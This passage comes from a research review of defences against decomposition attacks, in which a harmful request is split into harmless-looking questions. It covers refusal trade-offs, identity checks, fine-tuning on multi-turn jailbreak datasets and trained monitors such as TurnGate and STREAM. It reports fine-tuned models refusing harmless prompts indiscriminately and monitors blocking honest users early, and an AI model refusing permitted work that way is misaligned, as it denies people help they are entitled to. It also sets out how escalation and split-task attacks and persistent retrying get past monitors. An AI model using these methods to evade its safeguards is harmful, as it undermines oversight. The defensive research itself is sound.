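These figures apply when every honest user arrives through a fresh identity, like the attacker. At the other extreme, all the harmless requests for a given fragment come through one stable group that the service recognises, as if every photographer wrote from the same long-standing company account. The service can then pick one fragment per task, refuse the first request for it from any new group, and answer that group from then on. Honest users lose one request per task, 91 in all, and the attacker, who arrives as a newcomer and asks only once, is always refused that fragment.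 Stopping every attack now means refusing about 0.80% of the matched benign requests instead of 17.54%. The difference comes entirely from how honest users appear to the service, since the fragments and the harmless requests are the same in both cases.

The researchers also generated 800 random arrangements in which honest users shared groups to varying degrees. When the rule against newcomers could refuse at most 1% of matched benign requests, the median attack success rate was 80%. The rate was below 36% in the lowest twentieth of arrangements and above 91% in the highest twentieth. Nobody knows where real traffic lies in this range. Sun and colleagues present the arrangements as test conditions and do not claim that any resembles the customers of an actual service.

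If a defender can refuse only a small, fixed share of harmless requests, an attacker's chance of success approaches 100% as they keep retrying, even if the defender is ideal.

The researchers checked the one-attempt formula by simulating the stream of requests 65,000 times, and the results stayed within about half a percentage point of it. The replays kept the text, the order and the visible groups fixed and rotated which request belonged to the attacker. This builds role exchangeability into the test, so the agreement confirms the mathematics and the software but isn't evidence that the assumption holds for real users. The researchers also relaxed the assumption that tasks share no fragments. When 80% of the fragments served two tasks, the loss from stopping every attack fell from 17.54% to 13.41%. Their trial of ten policies is separate because eight of those policies are practical defences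 that have to judge requests from their text.

### Evidence from outside the record

The two worlds are indistinguishable only because everything the service can observe is the same in both. Evidence from outside the requests, about who is asking or what happens to the answer, can tell them apart. Wybitul proposes refusing dual-use requests by default and answering them for people whose credentials the provider has checked, such as researchers with a biosafety certificate.

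Some companies now do something similar for computer security. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", since the person asking may want to repair the code or break into it. The company therefore ties access to more capable or permissive models to identity and trust. To have some blocks lifted under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October 2026, an individual must show a government-issued photo ID and describe their security work. Organisations that want help with authorised attacks on their own systems must also confirm that someone with authority over those systems approves each test in advance.

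Checks like these can lower D in the formula. If six of the nine photographers had verified accounts that a forger could not obtain, the service could answer those six and refuse the other three along with the forger. Full protection would then require refusing three photographers instead of nine.

Verification can also limit how many identities one person uses. *Clear Human Web* (2026) cites Douceur's result that, without a central authority to certify identities, one party can always pose as many. It also repeats an objection from earlier research that demanding sensitive information drives users away. Anthropic has so far introduced identity checks for only a few uses, according to its *Identity verification on Claude*, and any company seems unlikely to ask for a passport before explaining how to print a photograph. Wybitul acknowledges that some harmful tasks may break down into pieces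 that are all essential for harmless purposes. A provider may then have no piece it could reasonably put behind a check.

Verifying a user's identity also does not establish their purpose. A forger can pass the check by showing their own genuine passport, and two verified people can share their answers. Controls on how answers are used address this more directly. Anthropic's programme, for instance, has a category for security firms whose own staff operate the model. The staff review the finished work before customers receive it, and customers never see the model's raw output. Customers therefore cannot simply collect answers and assemble them, though the firm's staff still could.

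### When everything happens in one session

The argument does not cover setting A when the model also combines the answers. If the ticket seller asks all four questions in one session and then asks the model to turn the answers into a plan for selling fake tickets, the record contains both the questions and the request to combine the answers. That request distinguishes the session from one whose answers nobody combines, so a model can in principle learn to refuse at that point without refusing the photographer.

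The formal result does not directly apply either if the ticket forger asks every question in one session and assembles the answers elsewhere, because the result requires the fragments to be spread over groups that the service cannot link. In a single session, the model has all the earlier questions in its context and can learn to refuse the final turn. But a simpler version of the problem remains, because the theatre volunteer may ask the same four questions in the same words. Given the same context, the model is as likely to refuse the volunteer as the forger.

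But far fewer honest people ask all four questions than ask any one of them. If only one of the nine people with harmless printing questions went on to ask the other three in the same session, refusing the final turn would block one honest user instead of nine. Training on whole conversations could therefore offer a much better tradeoff between stopping misuse and refusing honest users than training on single fragments, provided the model learns to track what it has already answered.

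## Experiments that fine-tune the model itself on multi-turn attacks

In 2024, Zhou and colleagues found that models answered harmful requests split into several questions, though they would have refused the same requests whole. They suggested fine-tuning models on multi-turn dialogues, which they thought could teach a model to refuse a consistent series of harmful questions. They were less hopeful about skilled attackers, who can split a task into questions that seem almost unrelated. They wrote that people can easily guess when two unrelated questions serve one bad purpose, but that language models lacked this ability. They ran no training experiment to test either prediction.

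Several groups have fine-tuned models on multi-turn attacks, and the models then resist such attacks much better. It is still unclear whether the models also learn to recognize a harmful request split into harmless-looking questions, because most of the training conversations escalate until the model gives an answer that is harmful by itself. A model can learn to refuse at that point without connecting the last question to the earlier ones.

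### Refusals at the harmful turn

In *LLMs know their vulnerabilities*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2024) built an early training set of this kind, SafeMTData. Their attack, which later papers call ActorAttack, starts with a person, book or organisation connected to the harmful subject and steers towards that subject over at most five turns. A conversation about fake tickets might start with a famous forgery trial and end with a request for the forger's methods. The researchers produced 1,680 such dialogues from 600 harmful requests. They used a judge model to find the first harmful answer in each dialogue and replaced that answer with a refusal.

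They then fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, a small open model, and attacked it with requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful tasks that they had kept out of the training data. ActorAttack's success rate fell from 78% to 32%.

Much of this improvement may not require dialogues. The researchers also tried *circuit breaking*, which trains a model to disrupt the internal representations associated with harmful content. Circuit breaking with only single requests as training data lowered the attack success rate to 28%, slightly below the rate after fine-tuning on the dialogues. Adding the dialogues to circuit breaking lowered it further, to 16.5%. The model trained without dialogues still stopped most of the attacks, presumably by recognising harmful content in a late answer.

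Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *X-Teaming*, built a much larger set, XGuard-Train, with 30,695 dialogues averaging 5.10 turns. They started from 10,000 harmful requests. For each attack, one model planned a conversation with an invented persona and a gradual approach, another carried it out, and a third scored the replies. When an attack succeeded, the researchers replaced the answer to the last question with a refusal, written by a model instructed to explain why that question was unsafe. The refusals therefore treat the last question as the problem, regardless of what the model answered earlier.

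The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on about 14,000 of these dialogues, mixed with general instruction data. They report in the paper's text that their own attack then succeeded 22.6% of the time, against 80.5% for a model trained on the general data alone. Their results table lists a 52.2% success rate against the trained model, but for a stronger version of the attack with more plans, turns and rewriting. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, later tested a model trained on this kind of data and measured a success rate of 58.3%, down from 90.8% for the undefended model. The training clearly helps, but how much depends on how persistent the attacker is.

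Neither set was built to contain strict decompositions, in which every answer is harmless by itself. In SafeMTData, the refusal in each dialogue replaces a harmful answer. An X-Teaming attack counts as successful only if a single answer gets the judge's top score for fulfilling the harmful request. If the ticket seller asked the four questions and combined the answers at home, no answer would qualify, so the dialogue would be in neither set. However, the judges knew the harmful goal, so they may have rated some answers harmful that would look harmless to someone who didn't know it, and a few closing turns could have been included for that reason.

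### Protection that depends on the attack

A model that had learned to track intent across a conversation should resist several kinds of multi-turn attack. Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on SafeMTData and tested it against two attacks. ActorAttack, which had been used to generate the training dialogues, succeeded 21.4% of the time. X-Teaming succeeded 91.8% of the time, compared with 85.5% against the same model without that training.

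XGuard-Train has a milder form of the same weakness. Each dataset protected best against the attack used to produce it. On Llama-3.1-8B, ActorAttack succeeded 18.9% of the time after training on XGuard-Train and 8.9% after training on SafeMTData, which was produced with ActorAttack.

The SafeMTData model also became much easier to attack as conversations got longer. X-Teaming succeeded on 19.5% of a small validation set when Rahman and colleagues limited it to two turns, and on 92.7% when they allowed eight. A longer conversation contains more evidence of what the attacker wants, but here that mattered far less than the extra chances it gave the attacker.

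### How refusing a topic can pass for combining

Suppose a developer writes 100 dialogues in which someone asks all four ticket questions and the assistant refuses at the last one, then mixes these with general conversations that never mention tickets. A model could fit this data by learning to refuse once it has answered the other three questions, or by learning to refuse late in any conversation about tickets. Both rules produce the same replies throughout the training set. If a model following either rule gives the desired reply a probability of 0.95, its loss is about 0.05 per example, so training does not favor the first rule over the second.

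This is the *shortcut problem*. A model can lower the loss as much by learning to refuse a topic as by learning to combine the questions. Including the earlier replies in the loss only partly fixes this. The model then learns to answer ticket questions at the start of a conversation, but it can still decide when to refuse by counting turns.

Hard negatives separate the two models. If the developer adds a dialogue in which the assistant answers three of the four questions and one harmless question about tickets, the model that combines the questions still has a loss of about 0.05 on the last reply. The model that refuses late in any conversation about tickets gives that reply a probability of at most 0.05, so its loss is at least 3.0, and training now pushes it strongly away from this shortcut.

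General chat data keep the model useful for other tasks, but they do little to teach it to distinguish the ticket seller from the theatre volunteer, because they rarely contain the kinds of questions that a harmful request is split into. Ren and colleagues originally mixed SafeMTData with UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations, and Rahman and colleagues used a general instruction mix.

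In *X-Boundary*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained three open models on SafeMTData and found signs of such a shortcut. They measured attack success before and after training, and how often each model refused harmless prompts. One of their four sets of harmless prompts, PHTest, contains prompts that resemble harmful ones. The figures below are for ordinary fine-tuning.

| Model | ActorAttack success, before and after | PHTest prompts refused, before and after |
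|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 58.5% → 19.5% | 13.7% → 57.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.0% → 21.0% | 5.6% → 53.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 70.0% → 37.5% | 13.0% → 58.7% |

Each PHTest prompt is presented without any earlier conversation, so a model that had learned to refuse because of earlier turns would have had no reason to refuse it. Lu and colleagues conclude that these models lower attack success partly by rejecting questions indiscriminately. However, the prompts are not fragments of the training tasks, so the result doesn't show which words or topics triggered the refusals. The models may have become more likely to refuse in general, which would also let them resist attacks without combining the questions.

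The researchers tried to reduce needless refusals by adding harmless questions on sensitive subjects, such as the effects of methamphetamine on the body, to the training data. Their method, which builds on circuit breaking, trains the model to keep its internal representations of such questions apart from those of refusals. On Llama-3-8B, ActorAttack succeeded 16.5% of the time under both this method and plain circuit breaking, but the share of PHTest prompts refused was 28.7% instead of 52.0%. Training on such questions can therefore prevent many needless refusals. However, it teaches the model to tell individual questions apart, which is a different skill from recognising that several acceptable questions together form a harmful request.

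### Training on the harmless-looking turns

If the refusal always comes at the end, the earlier turns serve only as context, but some researchers have also trained models to reply differently to those turns. The attack in *MUSE* uses three strategies: decomposition, adding background, and asking from a professional's point of view. Removing decomposition reduced the attack's success rate on Llama-3-8B from 35.8% to 29.1%, slightly more than removing either of the others did.

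The training examples from successful attacks still end with an openly harmful question. After each turn, the researchers put the original request to the model to see whether it would now answer, and they added that request to the end of the conversation to make the training example. The data also include risky middle turns, which had often led to a successful attack. On Qwen2.5-7B, ActorAttack's success rate was 57% before training, 38.5% after standard preference training and 14.5% after training that included the risky middle turns. The success rate of the researchers' own attack fell less overall, from 78.5% before training to 54.5% after standard training and 47.5% when the risky turns were included.

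Training on middle turns seems to have helped, but the results do not separate the effect of decomposition from that of the other two strategies. The researchers checked that the models kept their skills in mathematics, science and general knowledge, but those tests would not detect whether the models had started refusing harmless questions. Guo and colleagues, who also mix decomposition with other attacks, report that three rounds of training improved safety without causing over-refusal.

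He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Turns Matter*, come closest to testing what the harmless-looking turns contribute. They trained an attacker model, then looked for the turns its successful attacks depended on. For each earlier turn, they deleted the question and its answer and had the target model answer the last question again. If the new answer was harmless, they called the deleted turn *attack-critical*. In one analysis, 47.1% of the earlier turns in successful attacks were critical, and deleting any one of the others did not stop the attack.

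A critical turn in this sense matters because it makes the model more willing to answer the last question, whereas a fragment of a decomposed request matters because its answer supplies something the attacker needs. The ticket seller needs to know how to print at home even if this has no effect on how the model answers the question about resale sites. Some turns may also have counted as critical by chance, since the model produced a new answer each time and might have answered differently even with the full conversation.

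To build their training set, He and colleagues ran the attacker on 5,000 harmful requests and collected 4,464 successful conversations. They sorted the turns into two groups:

- 2,248 *latent-risk* turns, which were attack-critical although the model's answer was harmless by itself
- 4,777 *direct-harm* turns, which include the last turn of each attack and earlier turns with harmful answers

The researchers had a model write a better reply for each turn. For direct-harm turns, it wrote a refusal or pointed the user to a safe alternative. For latent-risk turns, it still answered the question but left out details that might help with later misuse and limited the advice to legitimate purposes. They then used preference training to make Qwen2.5-7B favour the new replies over the originals.

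None of the source conversations is a pure decomposition, because each ends in a harmful answer. They also tend to escalate. When He and colleagues had a guard model classify the attacker's questions, successful attacks typically began with safe questions and moved to more harmful ones. Still, the latent-risk turns are the closest to fragments in any of these training sets. The researchers trained the model with and without them, then ran three attacks on each version, using 159 HarmBench requests. The brackets give the number of successful attacks that the percentages imply.

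| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | ActorAttack | *MUSE* attack | He and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.2% (75) | 51.6% (82) | 87.8% |
| Trained on direct-harm turns only | 17.6% (28) | 1.3% (2) | 10.1% (16) |
| Trained on both kinds of turn | 15.7% (25) | 1.9% (3) | 9.4% (15) |

Training on direct-harm turns produced nearly all of the improvement. Adding the latent-risk turns lowered the average attack success rate from 9.64% to 9.01%, or from 46 to 43 successful attacks out of 477. He et al. attribute this drop to earlier intervention in the conversation, but a difference of three attacks could easily be chance. The gains on two sets of single-prompt attacks were similarly small.

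Harmless-looking turns may still be useful in training. They were in the training data for both versions, because the direct-harm examples include the conversation that led up to the harmful answer. The second version was also trained on new replies to the harmless-looking turns, so the experiment measures the value of changing those replies. It doesn't show what happens when the training data contain no earlier turns.

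The attacks also make such a benefit hard to detect. They succeed only when the model gives a harmful answer, and training on direct-harm turns already prevents most of those answers. If the ticket seller got four useful answers and combined them outside the conversation, the test would count this as a failed attack, so a model that withheld a crucial detail from one of those answers would score no better.

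He and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B on the older data sets. SafeMTData gave the best protection against ActorAttack, with a 3.1% success rate, but left 28.3% for their own attack, again working better against the attack it came from. Training on the *MUSE* data left 30.8% for ActorAttack and 6.3% for the *MUSE* attack. The original *MUSE* experiment had found the opposite order for a model of the same name, with 14.5% for ActorAttack and 47.5% for the *MUSE* attack. Differences in judges, attack settings and training can evidently change the results by more than the few points that separate many of these methods.

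### Narrower answers instead of refusals

The replies to latent-risk turns resemble those taught by OpenAI's safe-completion training for GPT-5, which also limits what an answer reveals instead of judging the user's intent. OpenAI's reward scores each answer by itself, whereas He and colleagues look at the whole attack to choose which replies should reveal less, so their training signal reflects what an answer contributes to later harm.

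But the model that writes the narrower replies is given the original harmful request, along with an instruction not to mention it, while the trained model will have only the conversation so far. Suppose the ticket seller begins by asking about security features, and this turn later proves to be attack-critical. The training example then pairs that one question with a cautious reply, and the trained model will tend to give the same reply to a fan who asks the question to check whether a ticket is real. Later in the conversation the model has more evidence, so it could narrow its replies more selectively.

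Unlike refusing at the end, narrowing can still work when the attacker combines the answers elsewhere. If the model leaves out a printing detail that the forger needs and cannot find otherwise, the forger's set of answers stays incomplete. The benefit depends on what the model leaves out. He and colleagues' instructions for the replies call for omitting risky details, but also for limits such as saying that the advice is only for legitimate use, which does not hinder someone who plans to ignore it.

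They do not report how much an attacker could still learn from the narrowed replies. The leakage measure of Glukhov and colleagues could be used to test this, with a second model trying to complete the task from the original replies and then from the narrowed ones. The difference would show how much the narrowing protects. Honest users would also have to be given the same replies to see how much help they lose.

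He and colleagues interpret their results as showing a better balance between safety and usefulness. The model's accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, was 34.2% before training, 35.6% after training with the latent-risk turns, and 32.0% after training without them. These scores suggest that the narrower replies did not damage the model's scientific knowledge. But they provide little evidence about whether the model needlessly withholds information from honest users, and the comparison includes no test of over-refusal.

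### Attacks described as task decomposition

Miah and colleagues trained a model to reason about the conversation before each reply. Their method, TRACE, shares its name with a different method in *Not All Turns Matter*. The model lists any signs of manipulation it finds, from a set of eleven that includes task-splitting, and weighs a harmless reading of the conversation against a harmful one. It then chooses to answer, answer cautiously or refuse.

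The training reduced the average success rate of seven kinds of attack on Llama-3.1-8B from 74.9% to 14.5%. Success rates fell from 90.8% to 20.8% for X-Teaming and from 98.3% to 21.7% for Chain-of-Attacks, two of the seven that the researchers describe as automating task decomposition. The same training gave similar results on Qwen3-8B.

These are the best results so far for attacks with that label, but neither attack tests decomposition on its own. X-Teaming succeeds only if the model gives a harmful answer, and its planned conversations move gradually towards one. The training set included conversations from both attacks, but the harmful tasks in the test were new, so the results show that the model can resist attack methods it was trained on when they are used for new tasks. Miah and colleagues give no separate figure for conversations in which every answer is harmless by itself.

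Their model avoided the surge in refusals that Lu and colleagues found. It fully answered 93.0% of the PHTest prompts, compared with 93.2% before training. The training data included 600 harmless conversations that build up to a sensitive question, and the second stage of training rewarded the model for answering such questions properly. Its resistance to attacks therefore probably doesn't come from indiscriminate refusal. But it could still be responding to a suspicious tone, a claimed profession or a steady drift towards a harmful subject, and a harmful request can be split into harmless-looking questions without any of these.

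### A test for combining

Researchers could test whether a model combines fragments by comparing its behaviour in four kinds of conversation. In the ticket example, they would ask all four questions in one session, ask them again with one replaced, ask each question alone, and ask all four as part of a harmless project. The replacement question should also be about tickets, such as how early they usually go on sale, so that the subject and number of turns stay the same.

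The table shows the last reply from three imaginary models. One combines the questions, another refuses whenever ticket security has come up, and the third refuses the fourth question in any conversation about tickets.

| Conversation | Combines the questions | Reacts to ticket security | Counts turns about tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four questions | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| The printing question replaced | Answers | Refuses | Refuses |
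| Each question alone | Answers all four | Refuses the security question | Answers all four |
| All four, for a theatre's box office | Answers | Refuses | Refuses |

A model that had only learned to refuse openly harmful questions would answer in every row, since none of the four questions is harmful by itself. This weakness would not be obvious from the attacks in these studies, because such a model could do very well against them.

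Researchers should replace each question in turn and vary the order so that each one sometimes comes last. Models refuse some of the time, so researchers would compare refusal rates. If a model refuses 80% of complete sets and 75% of sets with one question replaced, completing the set raises the refusal rate by only five percentage points. The tasks should also not be in the model's training data, because the model might otherwise have memorised which questions belong together.

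The last row needs a visible sign of the harmless project, such as a message where the volunteer describes the theatre. Without one, the conversation could be identical to the forger's. A forger could send the same message, so a developer may not want the model to trust it when the possible harm is severe. The row is still useful for testing whether the model takes the context into account.

Researchers have run parts of this test. He and colleagues deleted single turns from attacks, as in the second row, and measured whether the target still gave a harmful answer. They did this to select training data, and did not repeat it on the trained model to see whether it had learned to combine the turns. Lu and colleagues and Miah and colleagues tested harmless prompts alone, as in the third row, but took them from public collections instead of from the attack conversations. The 600 sensitive conversations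 used by Miah and colleagues are the closest to the fourth row, but they were training data and had no matching attack built from the same questions.

No published study appears to have fine-tuned the answering model only on harmful requests split into harmless-looking questions and then tested it on held-out split requests, though researchers have trained separate monitors on split tasks. Such a study would need conversations in which each answer is acceptable by itself and the model refuses or gives a narrower answer at the last turn. It would also need harmless conversations that contain all but one of the fragments, to serve as hard negatives.

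The models' size is another reason to leave Zhou and colleagues' doubt open. Apart from a 70-billion-parameter model in *MUSE*, the models in these training experiments have seven or eight billion parameters, probably far fewer than the strongest current models. A more capable model might learn to detect the connection between nearly unrelated questions with little extra training, or it might learn a subtler shortcut.

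## Experiments that train a separate monitor on split tasks

A monitor has a simpler job than the model it watches. It only has to decide whether an answer should reach the user, so its training does not have to preserve the ability to chat, write code or solve equations. Experiments with monitors therefore help to show whether a model can learn to combine the ticket seller's questions at all when its input includes the earlier turns, and how much a monitor can learn without them.

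### One fragment at a time

Brown and colleagues trained a monitor to recognise fragments without context. They began with Llama Guard 3, an eight-billion-parameter model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. The unsafe examples were fragments of questions from their own benchmark, which commercial models usually refuse. The safe ones were fragments of WMDP questions, which the same models almost always answer. They trained the monitor on 20% of each kind. The same small model had written all the fragments, so the monitor trained on the same attack it would face. They also ran the experiment with ordinary jailbreak prompts in place of the fragments.

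They report the results as AUC ("area under the curve"). The curve plots the share of unsafe prompts the monitor catches against the share of safe prompts it wrongly flags, as the threshold for flagging varies. The area equals the probability that the monitor gives a randomly chosen unsafe prompt a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen safe one. A perfect monitor has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5.

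| Prompts | AUC before training | AUC after training |
|---|---|---|
| Fragments | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Ordinary jailbreaks | 0.71 | 0.89 |

Training improved the detection of fragments about as much as that of jailbreaks, but fragments remained much harder to detect. A monitor would score 0.76 if it ranked 52% of the pairs correctly and the other 48% at random. It would score 0.89 if it ranked 78% correctly and only 22% at random.

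A jailbreak, like a scrambled prompt, still contains the harmful request, and training can teach a monitor to find it. A fragment of a split task doesn't contain that request, so if its wording is identical to that of a matched benign request, training can't raise the AUC for that pair above 0.5. Training can improve the monitor only where fragments differ from harmless questions in wording or subject.

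Even 0.76 may overstate the monitor's performance. Each label records which question a fragment came from, and GPT-4.1 produced the refused questions by rewriting WMDP questions to make them more dangerous. The refused questions may therefore differ from the others in subject matter or style in ways that help the monitor.

### Reading the whole conversation

Showing a monitor more turns does not help much if it has not learned to use them. *AgentHazard* (2026) tested existing safety monitors on harmful tasks for computer-use agents, split into steps. When the monitors saw only the first step, none flagged more than 5% of the tasks. When they saw every step, Llama Guard 3 flagged 27%, and three sizes of another monitor, Qwen3Guard, flagged between 15% and 17%. The largest Qwen3Guard model has more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest, so the paper suggests that the bottleneck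 is training data rather than model size.

Training on whole conversations can produce much better detectors. Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, built one from two networks. The first turns each message into a list of numbers without reading the others, and the second compares the messages. The detector caught 92.1% of the jailbreaks in a test set of 14,038 conversations, and 95.9% of its flags were correct. Detection became significantly worse when the researchers replaced the second network with a simple average over the messages, so the detector had evidently learned something about how the messages relate to each other.

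But that relation could be a steady escalation, a shift of role or a return to a refused topic, all of which the researchers wanted to catch, so the overall score does not show how well the detector recognises a set of harmless-looking questions. The detector also runs on complete conversations, by which time the ticket seller may already have every answer.

### Stopping at the closing turn

Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, trained a monitor called TurnGate to step in at the closing turn. At turn t, the monitor's input x_t contains the earlier questions and answers, the current question and the draft of the model's next answer. For a harmful goal g, the researchers define

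Suff(x_t, g) = 1 if the information in x_t would let a capable person achieve g, and 0 otherwise

The closing turn, t*, is the first turn for which Suff equals 1. If there is no such turn, as in every harmless conversation, t* is infinite. TurnGate does not have access to g. It reads x_t and either passes or blocks the draft before the user sees it. A block replaces the draft with a refusal and ends the conversation.

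TurnGate reads the draft because the same question can get very different answers. Suppose the ticket seller's last question is about home printing. If the draft only recommends a print shop, the seller still lacks a piece of the plan, so this isn't the closing turn. If the draft explains in detail how to get a professional result at home, this may be the closing turn. A monitor that reads only the questions can't check which kind of answer the model is about to give.

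The definition has the same weakness as the leakage measure, since what counts as sufficient depends on what the attacker already knows. Shen and colleagues acknowledge this and note that the closing turn can also depend on which model judges sufficiency. They treat their labels as estimates.

The training data comes from an automated attacker that explores a tree of possible conversations. It tries several next questions, reads the answers, and goes back to an earlier point when a route fails. At each turn, a judge model checks whether the information gathered so far is enough to fulfill the harmful request, and the conversation ends at the first turn where it is. A second model then rechecks that turn and the one before it.

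The resulting Multi-Turn Intent Dataset (MTID) has 8,000 harmful conversations about chemistry and computer security, 20 for each of 400 harmful requests. It also has 8,000 harmless conversations as hard negatives. In these, the same automated agent spent several turns pursuing benign requests that share technical vocabulary with the harmful ones.

MTID's second kind of negative example is the turns before the closing turn of a harmful conversation, which are all labeled "pass". These are probably more useful for teaching a monitor to combine questions, because a monitor that only blocked a topic would get them wrong.

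### How the training rewards good timing

TurnGate is a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Shen and colleagues first trained it on individual turns, with "pass" or "block" as the desired output. They then used reinforcement learning on the same recorded conversations, with a reward for each decision:

| Situation | Reward for passing | Reward for blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversation, before the closing turn | Positive | Negative, but less so near the closing turn |
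| Harmful conversation, at the closing turn | Negative | Positive |
| Harmless conversation | Positive | Negative |

The penalty for blocking too early is proportional to 1 − φ, where φ measures how close the block came to the closing turn. In one version, φ = t/t*, where t is the turn of the block and t* is the closing turn. If the seller's fourth question is the closing turn, a block at the second question has φ = 2/4 and gets half the full penalty. The training also counts the rewards of later turns towards earlier decisions.

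To see what the labels contributed, the researchers trained the same base model in three simpler ways. They tested all four versions on conversations that started from new requests. The last three columns break down the results for the harmful conversations.

| Training | Harmless conversations passed | Blocked at closing turn | Blocked earlier | Never blocked in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One label per conversation | 60.9% | 28.2% | 62.9% | 8.9% |
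| One label per turn | 93.0% | 16.3% | 9.8% | 73.8% |
| One label per turn, weighted by reward | 84.0% | 34.3% | 27.8% | 37.9% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning (TurnGate) | 83.4% | 41.4% | 40.9% | 17.7% |

Training clearly improved the monitor. Given the same conversations and drafts, the untrained Qwen3-4B missed 70.8% of the harmful conversations and blocked 24.7% of the harmless ones, while TurnGate missed 17.7% and blocked 16.6%. Some of this gap comes from the instructions, which were to judge whether the exchange produced harmful content. An answer about home printing does not, so an untrained model would be right to pass it. The monitor could learn to consider sufficiency only from its training data.

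When Shen and colleagues trained a monitor with one unweighted label per turn, it missed nearly three quarters of the attacks and scored lower overall than a monitor trained with one label per conversation (0.36 against 0.57). This contradicts their claim that training with one label per conversation consistently does worse than the turn-level methods. Most turns in the data should be allowed, so a monitor can fit the labels fairly well by almost never blocking. The turn labels became useful once the researchers gave more weight to the most important decisions.

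They also attribute the gain from reinforcement learning to better timing, although the monitor got no better at finding the turn where the answers became sufficient. It got better at telling harmful conversations from the hard negatives. The share of missed attacks fell by 20 percentage points, of which about 13 points became early blocks and seven became blocks at the closing turn. Of the attacks the monitor blocked, 55% were blocked at the closing turn before reinforcement learning and 50% afterwards.

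### Who the early blocks would affect

An early block stops the attack, but it can also stop honest users. Before the closing turn, the user has by definition not received enough for the harmful task, and an honest person could have had the same conversation and stopped there. For example, someone who sells spare concert tickets might ask three of the forger's four questions, and TurnGate would treat the two people the same up to that point. For honest users whose conversations match an attack up to the turn before the last, the false block rate would be about 41%, compared with 16.6% for the hard negatives. The scores also imply that the early blocks came about two turns too soon on average.

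Ordinary traffic should be easier to classify than the hard negatives, because most conversations have nothing to do with dangerous chemistry or hacking. If it were equally hard and ten conversations in 10,000 were harmful, TurnGate would block about eight of the ten harmful conversations and roughly 1,660 harmless ones.

The main results don't show how much TurnGate gains from reading the draft. One untrained monitor based on GPT-5.2 read the questions, answers and draft, and missed 78.7% of attacks. Another read only the questions and missed 41.2%, but it blocked twice as many harmless conversations. The monitors' instructions also differed, because only the second was told to consider what the user's requests could achieve together. A fair test would train a second TurnGate without the drafts.

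### Does TurnGate combine the turns?

A monitor could also do well on MTID by judging each exchange alone, if the closing exchange usually looks worse than the others. It does in Shen and colleagues' example of a harmful conversation. The user asks about the security of cryptocurrency payments, then about a technical safeguard "in a cryptocurrency phishing context", and finally how to use such safeguards in a phishing website. The last question would be suspicious in any conversation. The example is closer to escalation than to the ticket seller's four questions, although the attack method is meant to make each turn look harmless.

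Hiding the earlier turns would show whether TurnGate combines information across the conversation. If it blocked as many closing turns when it saw only the last question and draft, it would not be combining anything. The published comparisons include no such control. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), a test for models that handle both images and text, uses a related design in which two conversations begin differently but share their later questions. In one pair, the user first asks either where on a cliff to push someone off or what safety precautions to take there. A model that treats the later questions alike is ignoring the beginning. But the harmful opening states the user's intent outright, so a version for split tasks would have to replace one fragment with another harmless question.

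### Persistent attackers and unfamiliar tasks

Shen and colleagues also ran the automated attacker directly against TurnGate, letting it change its route whenever the monitor blocked it. The attack succeeded 26% of the time with the smallest budget of five attempts, and just under 68% of the time with five times that budget. Other monitors did worse, with the attack succeeding about 77% of the time against the best of them.

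This attacker was the same program that had generated the training conversations, so the researchers also tried a different one, a multi-agent jailbreak, on a subject that the monitor had not trained on. TurnGate again reduced the success rate, though by less. It also helped to protect Gemini 3.1 Pro, although all of TurnGate's training conversations came from GPT-5.2. On harmful requests from three public collections, it reduced the attacker's success in 10 of 12 categories. The largest reduction was 45%, for illegal goods, according to the project page *TurnGate* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026). One of the other two categories was malware and hacking, which is surprising because the monitor had trained on computer security.

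Recorded conversations give a more detailed picture of how well the training carries over to a new subject:

| Tested on | Trained on | Attacks missed | Harmless conversations blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer security | Computer security | 20.8% | 7.1% |
| Computer security | Chemistry | 50.3% | 13.7% |
| Chemistry | Chemistry | 11.8% | 2.6% |
| Chemistry | Computer security | 41.2% | 26.1% |

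On an unfamiliar subject, the monitor missed more than twice as many attacks and blocked more harmless conversations, though Shen and colleagues describe the loss as moderate. It still did better overall than the untrained monitors, so some of what it learned was general. Much of the rest seems to have been knowledge of which chemical or security details complete a task. That may be unavoidable, because judging whether a set of answers is sufficient requires knowing something about the task.

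### A moderator that warns the model

*SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* trains a moderator, STREAM, that only adds warnings to the user's prompt and leaves the final decision to the answering model. The researchers collected 2,177 conversations from known attacks, including ActorAttack, and human raters marked each turn for malicious intent and severity. A language model then wrote the reasoning behind each rating, and the researchers fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the annotated conversations.

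STREAM reduced ActorAttack's success rate against GPT-4.1 from 62% to 14%, and reduced the success rate of Crescendo, the escalation attack, from 88% to 18%. X-Teaming's success rate fell only from 100% to 90%. Without the fine-tuning, the same small model reduced ActorAttack's success rate only to 58%, so most of that reduction came from the training data.

At most one of these three attacks tests split tasks. Crescendo depends on escalation, and X-Teaming leads up to a harmful answer. ActorAttack comes closest. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) classes ActorBreaker, a related set of conversations, as a decomposition attack in which no single turn is harmful. The questions may each be harmless, but an attack succeeds in STREAM's test only if a judge gives the model's output the worst possible harm score. The test therefore probably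 contains almost no split tasks in the strict sense.

The raters knew the attacker's goal from the outset, so they could mark an early question as malicious even if it would look innocent to anyone else. A moderator trained on such labels may learn to warn whenever the subject comes up, even if the conversation is harmless. The researchers report no test on harmless conversations that would show whether this happens. On a test of general knowledge, GPT-4.1's accuracy dropped from 91.3% to 87.2% with STREAM in place.

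### When a warning still helps

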